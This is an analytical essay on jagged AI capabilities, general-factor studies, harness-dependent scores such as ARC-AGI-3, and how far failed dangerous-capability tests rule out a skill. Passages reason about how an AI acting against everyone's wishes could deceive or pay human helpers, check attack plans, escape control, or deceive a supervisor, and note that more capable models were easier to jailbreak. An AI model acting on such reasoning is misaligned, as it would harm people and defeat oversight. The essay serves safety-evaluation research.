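A third cause is the form in which a model receives its input. Language models receive text as tokens, which are often chunks of several letters, so a word such as "strawberry" may arrive as two or three tokens. To count the letters, the model must have learned how each token is spelled, while a person can just look. This explains why fluent models could fail at a task that children find easy. Models may have a similar problem with clocks, because they convert a picture into a series of numerical codes and may lose the exact angle of a hand. VentureBeat's *Frontier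 models are failing one in three production attempts* explains that reading a clock takes several steps and that an error in any of them can spoil the answer, so even a small loss would matter.

If these explanations are right, the direction of progress is partly predictable. Hacking is easy to check automatically, as Beren pointed out, so anyone who knew how companies train models could have guessed that it would improve early. The same reasoning suggests that manipulating a person over several months would improve more slowly, because it is hard to check and poorly recorded. This prediction is weaker, because a model can also learn manipulation from fiction, history and published private messages, or as a side effect of other training.

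### Whether the gaps are closing

AI models are improving at many of the tasks they do badly. When ClockBench was new, The Decoder reported that the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. The best score was 39.4% on the later leaderboard and 50.1% in the *AI Index Report 2026*. These figures are not perfectly comparable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed from 13.3% to 18.9% between The Decoder's report and the leaderboard, but that change is too small to explain the improvement. On OSWorld, which tests whether AI can use ordinary computer programs, Stanford HAI reports a rise from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of human performance.

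Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of hundreds of small games with no instructions, rose faster still. When François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, ordinary people could solve every game and no leading AI system had mastered any. In September, OpenAI claimed 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) confirms that figure for a setup with features that OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. In the foundation's standard setup, which it uses to compare models, Astra scored 62.7%.

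In the ten-domain profiles, by contrast, whether GPT-5 is more jagged than GPT-4 depends on whether a single domain is included. The standard deviation of the domain scores, which is the measure of spread used in J, grew slightly from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5. All of that growth comes from long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero while most other domains improved. Without that domain, the standard deviation is about 2.7 points for GPT-4 and 2.6 for GPT-5.

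Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain jagged, but they consider the possibility that jaggedness is temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked. The evidence so far shows only that models are catching up with people on many tasks that people find easy and that researchers have made into tests. Most of these tests have a maximum score not far above the human score, so they can show that models' weaknesses are shrinking but not how much their strengths have grown.

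### A project with one weak stage

The main argument that unevenness makes AI safer is that causing a complicated harm requires many skills. Suppose a harmful project has five stages, and a system must succeed at all of them. If the stages are independent and the system succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it completes the project about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If its success rate is only 10% at one stage and 95% at the other four, it completes the project about 8% of the time.

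Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point by comparing a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. They warn that a system could score 90% on their scale and still be badly impaired if it could not store new memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the idea into the score itself by replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages:

Mₚ = [ (1/n) · Σsᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

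Here the s values are the scores in n domains. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and in the extreme case the result is simply the lowest score. Fourati takes the average result for values of p from −1 to 1. On that measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total.)

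The exact numbers deserve little weight. When p is zero or below, a single score of zero would make the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the final score depends partly on the number chosen. The measure is also designed for generality, which requires competence in every domain, while a particular harm doesn't require them all. A system that can't recognise a musical rhythm scores low in one of the ten domains, but that weakness won't stop it from writing an exploit. A weakness offers protection only if the harm requires the missing skill. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this by listing AI that could wage cyberwarfare or create a pandemic among the systems that might arrive before AGI.

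Even when the harm does require the missing skill, someone else may supply it. If a person takes over the weak stage and succeeds 95% of the time, the project's chance of success returns to 77%. A helper who succeeds only 60% of the time would still raise it from 8% to 49%. Finding such a helper may be easy, because a system with uneven skills is often weak at things most people do well. For example, a criminal can read a clock or carry a parcel if the model can't.

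Mollick came across a harmless version of this. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about planned public works, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped before the launch because he worried that customers would pay for a poor product. He also did not know how well Fable would handle sales and marketing, but he suspected that a few hours of human work a week would fill the gap well enough for a real attempt.

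Software can compensate for a weakness too. Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortions" to mean ways of using a strength to cover a weakness, such as giving a model a huge amount of text to read because it can't form lasting memories, or a search engine because its recall is unreliable. The effect of software can be large. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 62.7% to 99.9% with different software around the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, they would help least with the long plans that matter most to premise 3.

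A human helper can't always fill in where a system is weak, because some stages require skills that are also rare among people, such as growing a dangerous virus in a laboratory. A system acting against everyone's wishes would also have no willing helper, so it would have to deceive or pay someone. Unevenness is therefore better protection against a system that acts alone than against a person who misuses one. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a very uneven system may depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, which would probably make it less likely to escape human control.

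Most tests measure AI working alone, not what a person and a model can do together. The *AI Index Report 2026* describes proposals for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Supporters want them mainly because they resemble real use. They would also test misuse better, since they would show whether an ordinary person can fill the gaps in a dangerous project.

### Spikes above a rising floor

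Under their safety policies, leading companies mostly look for spikes, such as a sudden improvement in hacking or in knowledge of biological weapons. Morris and colleagues want companies to track the floor as well, meaning a system's general level of ability. They argue that a higher floor makes dangerous spikes more likely and more useful, because an attack draws on reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. They also think a system with a very low floor is unlikely to affect society much, however good it is at mathematics.

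The five-stage project shows why the floor matters. In this table, the system succeeds at four stages 95% of the time, and only the fifth changes:

| Success at the weak stage | Average over the five stages | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 8% |
| 50% | 86% | 41% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% |

When the weak stage improves from 10% to 50%, the average rises by only 8 points, but the system becomes five times as likely to complete the project. Improving the four strong stages from 95% to 99% instead would raise the chance of completion from about 8% to about 10%. The skill that makes the system dangerous might be an ordinary one, such as keeping accurate notes over several weeks, so a company that watched only for spikes in hacking ability would miss the change.

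In this example, the profile becomes more even as the danger rises, so jaggedness falls. Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in J may be an early warning of safety problems. That seems right only if people check which skills changed, since J could fall because a model had learned to read clocks or because it had gained the last skill it needed for an attack. The researchers do not claim to have shown how jaggedness relates to actual harm, and they call for experiments on it.

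A system with very uneven capabilities can also be dangerous because of what it lacks. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow area but not enough common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a badly defined goal without foreseeing the consequences. Weak judgment would then make an accident more likely, even though weak planning would make a deliberate attack less likely.

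### Errors on long tasks

Some dangerous plans would also require a system to stay on course for a long time. A system that kept changing its approach would be poor at a month-long deception, even if it was good at each part. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, was an attempt to measure how consistent models are when they fail.

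They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when a model always fails in the same way and 1 when its errors have no consistent direction.

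On programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. If a model's code passes a test in 80% of attempts, the error is 0.20, of which 0.04 is bias² and 0.16 is variance, so the incoherence (variance divided by error) is 0.8. If the code passes in only 20% of attempts, the error is 0.80, the variance is still 0.16, and the incoherence is 0.2. For a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate. High incoherence therefore means the model is failing at things it can sometimes do.

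The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than usual were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

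Among the Qwen3 models in the study, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

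Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary of the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, this is evidence against the part of the worry in which a system secretly follows a long plan of its own.

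Incoherence measures what share of a model's error comes from inconsistency, not how often the model fails. A model that fails at 5% of its tasks, almost always inconsistently, is much better at carrying out a plan than one that fails at half of them in a consistent way. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models were more capable, even though their remaining errors were less consistent. Inconsistency also helps someone who can try again, since the next attempt may work.

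The study does not cover the case that worries safety researchers most, in which training rewards the wrong goal. Every task with a measurable bias had a known target, and the researchers believe that training did not do so for these tasks. They say that if developers did reward the wrong goal, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improved. The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, so it also does not cover newer models.

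Correction can also reduce the inconsistency. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They note that this is often impossible in the real world, because a system can't undo an action and try again. But it can check much of its work before acting. For the Auden course, Fable 5.2 had other agents criticise every word and compare its claims with the sources. A system that planned an attack could check its plan in the same way, and inconsistency would then be a problem only in the steps it could not rehearse.

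## How much a general capability score says about a dangerous skill

Jaggedness compares AI with people, so it doesn't show how well one AI skill predicts another. Every model could be better at mathematics than at reading clocks, and the models could still rank in the same order on both tests. A new model's mathematics score would then be a good guide to how well it reads clocks. The best reply to premise 5 relies on this kind of correlation. If hacking, planning and deception improve along with everything else, a company that tracks one general score will get some warning of dangerous skills, including ones it has never tested.

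### How researchers look for a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis to ask whether a few underlying abilities could explain why. AI researchers have borrowed the method and apply it to a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 when the scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they have no consistent relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

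They then put every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fit an equation. With a single factor, it is:

score = λ × g + remainder

Here g is the model's position on the general factor, in the same standard units, and λ is the test's loading, its correlation with that factor. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in models' scores that the factor explains, so the factor explains 64% of the variance on a test with a loading of 0.8. If one factor leaves too much variance unexplained, researchers add others.

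Many studies use a simpler method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It doesn't separate out the part of a score that is specific to one test, such as errors caused by confusing instructions. To decide how many components or factors are real, researchers often repeat the calculation on random numbers and keep only those that explain more of the variation than the random ones do.

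### One factor, or a few

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or about 82% together. The factor equations fitted the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), so a single score would have hidden this trade-off.

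A larger study found a much stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The researchers had also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

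They suggest that the factor is stronger in AI partly because the tests were long and models don't get tired. They also admit that the tests were narrow. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and none measured spatial ability.

Ruan and colleagues' forecasting method assumes that a few underlying abilities drive most scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), they report that three principal components explained about 97% of the variance in scores. The first was a general capability, and the others emphasised mathematics and code. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the study covered 77 models and seven benchmarks, and that the first component explained about 80% of the variance.

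The result holds for recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. Across 96 of these configurations and 12 benchmarks, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. The four benchmarks that tested paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools did not form a separate factor, even though such work is closer to dangerous tasks than exam questions are.

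*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, provides similar evidence within one dangerous field. A single component explained 95% of the variance across 23 tasks. But the audit covered only ten models and compared cybersecurity tasks with one another, not with general ability.

The number of factors depends on how finely researchers divide the skills. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that six benchmarks, taken by 4,576 models, contained only as much independent information as 1.7 unrelated tests. When it split the benchmarks into 43 subtasks, using a smaller group of models, the estimate rose to 4.5. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates about seven dimensions for 31 benchmarks. That is probably too high, because the paper filled in missing scores with averages, which tends to weaken correlations. But a dangerous skill may be as narrow as one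 of *BenchScope*'s subtasks, and the strong correlations between whole benchmarks may not extend to it.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a number that people can follow over time. An ordinary average wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the same tests and the best models now score near the maximum on many old ones. Epoch AI instead fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

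expected score = σ(s × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise. σ is the same kind of S-shaped function that van Adrichem and colleagues use in their forecasts. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI infers the difficulties from models tested on several of the same benchmarks, and these overlaps also let it compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

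By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should score about 12% and GPT-5 about 88%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. A rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

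The index can't show that only one dimension exists, because its formula assumes one. The evidence for a single dimension comes from how well the formula fits. In an analysis of about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so category made little difference. The index's correlations with these benchmarks had a median of 0.90 and a low of 0.46, but the median is inflated because Epoch AI calculates the index from them.

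Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its field. So Epoch AI, which makes the index, accepts premise 5 for specialised models.

### The second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the general dimension doesn't explain. In the data behind the index, the first principal component captured about half the variance, less than in most of the other studies. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tests of office work, computer use and running a simulated factory, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

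Claude is strong at coding but weak at advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding and on models that act autonomously. Epoch AI treats this pattern as weak evidence about why benchmark scores move together. In what it calls the "deep" world, performance on very different tasks depends on one underlying ability, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in either world. Claude's results slightly favour the contingent one, because its strength in coding didn't carry over to advanced mathematics.

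In the deep world, a general score gives good warning even of skills that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it gives warning only of skills that developers are already working on, and a company could train a model to hack without its general score moving much. But untargeted skills would also appear less often in that world, which weakens premise 1. The five-premise argument depends on an intermediate case, where training carries over strongly to some untargeted skills but not to everything on the usual tests. Opus 5's sudden improvement at developing exploits fits that case if Anthropic did exclude hacking tasks from the model's training.

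Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the results follow the general dimension. This would be hard for outsiders, because they don't know what was in the training data and so can't tell what is unusual for a model.

### Weapons knowledge and other safety tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared models' general ability with their scores on tests that safety researchers use. They were concerned that companies could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component as a general score. It explained 70.8% of the variance, and the equivalent component for 27 base models, which had not been through chat training, explained 78.3%. They calculated how closely scores on each safety test followed the general score.

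One test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues give lower scores to models with more hazardous knowledge, so they report negative correlations. In this table, a positive number means that models with higher general scores had more of the named quality.

| Quality | Correlation with the general score |
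|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 0.88 |
| Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | 0.86 |
| Hazardous knowledge of chemistry | 0.81 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Repeating the user's opinions back (sycophancy) | 0.67 |
| Resisting people's attempts to talk it out of its safety training | −0.31 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two of the ordinary capability benchmarks was 0.675. A new benchmark that correlated that strongly with each of the 12 would correlate at about 0.81 with their average. Weapons knowledge therefore followed general ability at least as closely as an ordinary academic test would. A company that knew only a model's general score could have made a good estimate of the model's hazardous knowledge. This is the best single result in favour of the reply to premise 5.

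The correlation between WMDP scores and general capability scores is limited evidence about danger. Knowing facts about viruses is different from being able to grow one. WMDP also has the same multiple-choice format as many of the capability benchmarks, which probably raises the correlation. And the models ranged from a Qwen with 500 million parameters to the largest open models of early 2024, which almost any test of knowledge would put in roughly the same order.

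The last two rows of the table measure propensities, which the five premises don't cover. But these rows matter to anyone who uses a capability score to measure overall danger, because the more capable models in this group were somewhat easier to jailbreak.

### The size of what a general score misses

A correlation of 0.8 sounds high, but it leaves a lot of room for surprises. It is close to the average loading of 0.81 in Ilić and Gignac's study and to the lowest of the three weapons-knowledge results. In standard units, for a skill whose correlation with the general factor is r:

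skill = r × g + remainder

The remainder is uncorrelated with g, so its variance is 1 − r². At r = 0.8, the variance is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so models with identical general scores would still vary in this skill 60% as much as models overall.

Suppose there are 50 such skills and their remainders are independent and normally distributed. The largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.25, so a model's most surprising skill should be about 1.35 standard deviations (2.25 × 0.6) above what its general score implies. If the model had exactly average general ability, that skill would be at the level typical of models whose general ability is about 1.7 standard deviations above average, higher than that of about 95% of models.

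The figures are an illustration, and they depend on the correlation and on how many of the skills are dangerous. The most surprising of the 50 could be something harmless, such as writing limericks. This table shows how far above expectation the highest skill would be, on average, if five of the skills were dangerous or if all 50 were:

| Correlation with general ability | Standard deviation of the remainder | Highest of 5 skills | Highest of 50 skills |
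|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.80 |

The general score is much more reliable for a single skill chosen in advance. The average surprise is zero, and at r = 0.8 the chance that the skill is 1.35 or more above expectation is only about 1.2%. The reply to premise 5 is therefore much stronger against a worry about one particular skill than against a worry that some skill will be unexpectedly high.

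These assumptions are unlikely to be exactly right. Some of the remainder in real data is noise from imperfect tests, so the true gaps are smaller. Remainders are probably correlated across related skills, such as writing exploits and moving through a computer network. That would make the largest gap smaller on average, but a model with one unexpectedly strong hacking skill would probably have others, which is more dangerous if an attack needs several. A normal distribution also makes very large gaps extremely rare, but a developer could produce one by training a model intensively on a single skill.

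### Models of similar ability

Most of these studies compare very different models, but people assessing danger often want to compare a new model with its closest competitors. Correlations shrink when the models are more alike, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Take a skill with a correlation of 0.8 across all models, and suppose that the leading models vary only a third as much in general ability as the whole sample does. General ability can then produce differences in the skill with a standard deviation of only 0.8 / 3, or 0.27. The remainder still has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the correlation among the leading models is:

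0.27 / √(0.27² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.41

In the whole sample, the general score explains 64% of the variance in the skill, but among the leading models it explains only about 16%. This is also an illustration, since the one-third figure is invented. The calculation assumes that the relationship is linear and that the part of the skill the score doesn't explain varies as much among the leading models as among the rest.

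Epoch AI warns about the same effect in its own correlations. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart come in a similar order on almost any test. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, two sets of benchmarks with no tests in common put about 62% of pairs of models in the same order (50% would be chance), and only 59% among the top 20 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, but the correlation between the programming benchmark HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU was 0.04. That paper's core analysis had only 19 models, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

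Restricting the range of models doesn't always weaken a correlation this much. *BenchScope* found a correlation of 0.88 between two reasoning and knowledge benchmarks even among models with at least 30 billion parameters. When two tests measure nearly the same thing, their scores have little independent variation, so the correlation stays high. It falls most for skills that are only moderately correlated with general ability across the full range of models.

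### What the factor measures

The general factor may reflect model size rather than ability. Larger models are better at most things, so scores from a mix of small and large models will correlate even if the skills have nothing else in common. Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's number of parameters. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but the skills still correlate among models of the same size.

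Kearns makes the stronger claim that the general factor is an illusory stand-in for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the data gives one dominant factor that accounts for 72% of the variance the tasks share. When Kearns transformed the scores to allow for S-shaped growth and added model size to the equations, this factor split into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the transformation without model size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have caused most of the change. Kearns's equations also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis slightly better than principal components did, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

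Most leading companies no longer publish model size, so Zhu used release date instead. The date explained about half the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to about 60%. As Zhu notes, later models really are better, so the trend isn't just noise. Zhu also tested whether one factor was enough to predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Three factors did slightly better than one with the best-performing statistical methods and slightly worse with another type of method, so using only one leaves out a little useful information.

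For an alarm, it doesn't matter much whether the factor is ability or size, as long as dangerous skills increase with it. The distinction would matter if developers changed how they improve models. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at one kind of task without adding parameters, so a relationship measured when developers mainly made models larger may not hold for models improved this way.

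The choice of tests is a more serious problem for the reply, because these studies can only correlate skills that somebody decided to test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong general factor it found partly as a flaw in current testing, since the factor suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Even within BIG-Bench Hard, Kearns found a correlation of only 0.11 between a test of sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. People also build benchmarks around skills that developers want, and those are the skills that would rise together if Epoch AI's contingent world is the real one. Weapons knowledge is a useful exception because most developers don't want their models to have it. But models can learn it from the same kinds of text that teach ordinary science, and it is less clear that they could learn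 to deceive a supervisor for a month that way.

### When a general score is enough warning

A general score is most useful as a warning about a dangerous skill when researchers have already measured that skill in many models and the change over time is large. If hazardous knowledge of biology has risen with general ability over several generations of models, a company can expect a much more capable model to have more of it, and can prepare safeguards before testing for it.

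A company that uses a general capability score to decide when to test for a dangerous skill has to start testing early, because the score doesn't fully predict the skill. Suppose the skill becomes dangerous at 2 standard deviations above average and its correlation with the general score is 0.8. A typical model reaches that level when its general score is 2.5 standard deviations above average. But if the company wants no more than a 5% chance that a model below the testing threshold already has the dangerous skill, it should start testing directly at about 1.3. With 50 such skills, if the parts the score doesn't predict are independent and normally distributed, keeping the chance of missing any of them below 5% means starting at about 0.2. That would include more than 40% of all models, so the general score would hardly save the company any work.

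A general capability score is a poor way to decide which of several leading models is the most dangerous, because those models have similar general ability and most of the differences in their dangerous skills come from other factors. The score is also unreliable after a developer has trained a model heavily in one field, or after training has rewarded a skill by accident. Mythos Preview's lead in hacking may have been an example. If nobody has measured a skill, a company can't work out which general score should trigger a warning, because it can only learn how closely the skill follows general ability by testing the skill.

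## What a low score can and cannot rule out

Suppose a company tests a model for a dangerous skill, and the model fails. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but the test didn't bring it out. How reassuring the result should be depends mainly on the test's detection rate, the chance that a model with the skill would pass.

Let p be the company's estimate, before the test, of the probability that the model has the skill, and let d be the detection rate. If models without the skill never pass, the probability that a model has the skill after failing is:

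p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p = 20% and d = 60%, then 200 out of 1,000 such models would have the skill. Of those 200, 80 would fail the test, as would the 800 models that lack the skill. The probability that a failing model has the skill is therefore 80/880, or about 9%. If the test detected the skill 95% of the time, only 10 of the 200 would fail, and the probability would be 10/810, or about 1%.

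| Detection rate | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no test covers the skill) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

However many tests the company runs, they don't change the probability that the model has a skill none of them covers, unless that skill is correlated with a tested one.

Nobody knows a test's detection rate exactly, and even a small chance that the test is broken matters a lot. Suppose a test detects the skill 95% of the time when it works, but there is a 10% chance that it was set up so badly that no model could pass. If a model had a 20% chance of having the skill before the test, failing lowers that chance to about 3.5%, which is nearly three times what it would be if the test certainly worked. A second test helps only if it doesn't share the first one's faults. Failing two independent tests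 with 60% detection rates would lower the 20% chance to about 4%, but if both tests run on the same faulty software, it might fall only to about 9%.

### Elicitation and the software around the model

Elicitation means the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to get a system's best performance. Much of it depends on the harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The clearest recent example of this dependence is ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions.

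OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on these games. The company found this odd, because the model had finished a Pokémon game and, by OpenAI's account, solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's staff read the model's attempts and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again before each move (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness began to drop the oldest part of this record once it passed 175,000 characters.

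OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning and, instead of cutting old material, used compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from there. With these two settings changed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

GPT-6 Astra's results show the same effect at a higher level. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

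| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each harness, at different effort levels. At the same high setting, the gap is 45 points. Astra did far better in the second harness with reasoning turned off than in the first with reasoning at the maximum. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

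News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That belief and the need for fair comparisons are good reasons to report the lower score, but someone trying to rule out a skill needs the higher one. A low score in a plain harness shows only that the model can't do the task in that harness, and a person who wants to misuse the model can choose the software around it. OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT.

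### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies have widely used to track coding skill. Each problem comes from a real request to fix or improve an open-source program. The model gets the request and the code but not the tests used to grade its work. The program's developers wrote many of those tests to check their own solution, so a model can solve the problem in another way and still fail.

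OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

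OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures, and faulty problems could explain most of them.

The same audit also found evidence that some scores were too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the setting memorised from the program's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for some problems, so those problems were probably in their training data. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, and the score alone does not show which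 effect is larger.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark, though only about 70% of its tasks work properly, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions.

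### Tests that are too easy

A saturated test makes a stronger model look no better than its rivals, because all of them score near the maximum. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses an S-shaped curve to relate a model's capability to its expected score on a benchmark. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 98.2% and a model at 160 about 99.8%, a difference of less than one problem if the benchmark has 40. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 155, the two models should score about 27% and 73%.

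Epoch AI explains that saturated benchmarks hid much of the gap in hacking ability between GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview until researchers released harder ones, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

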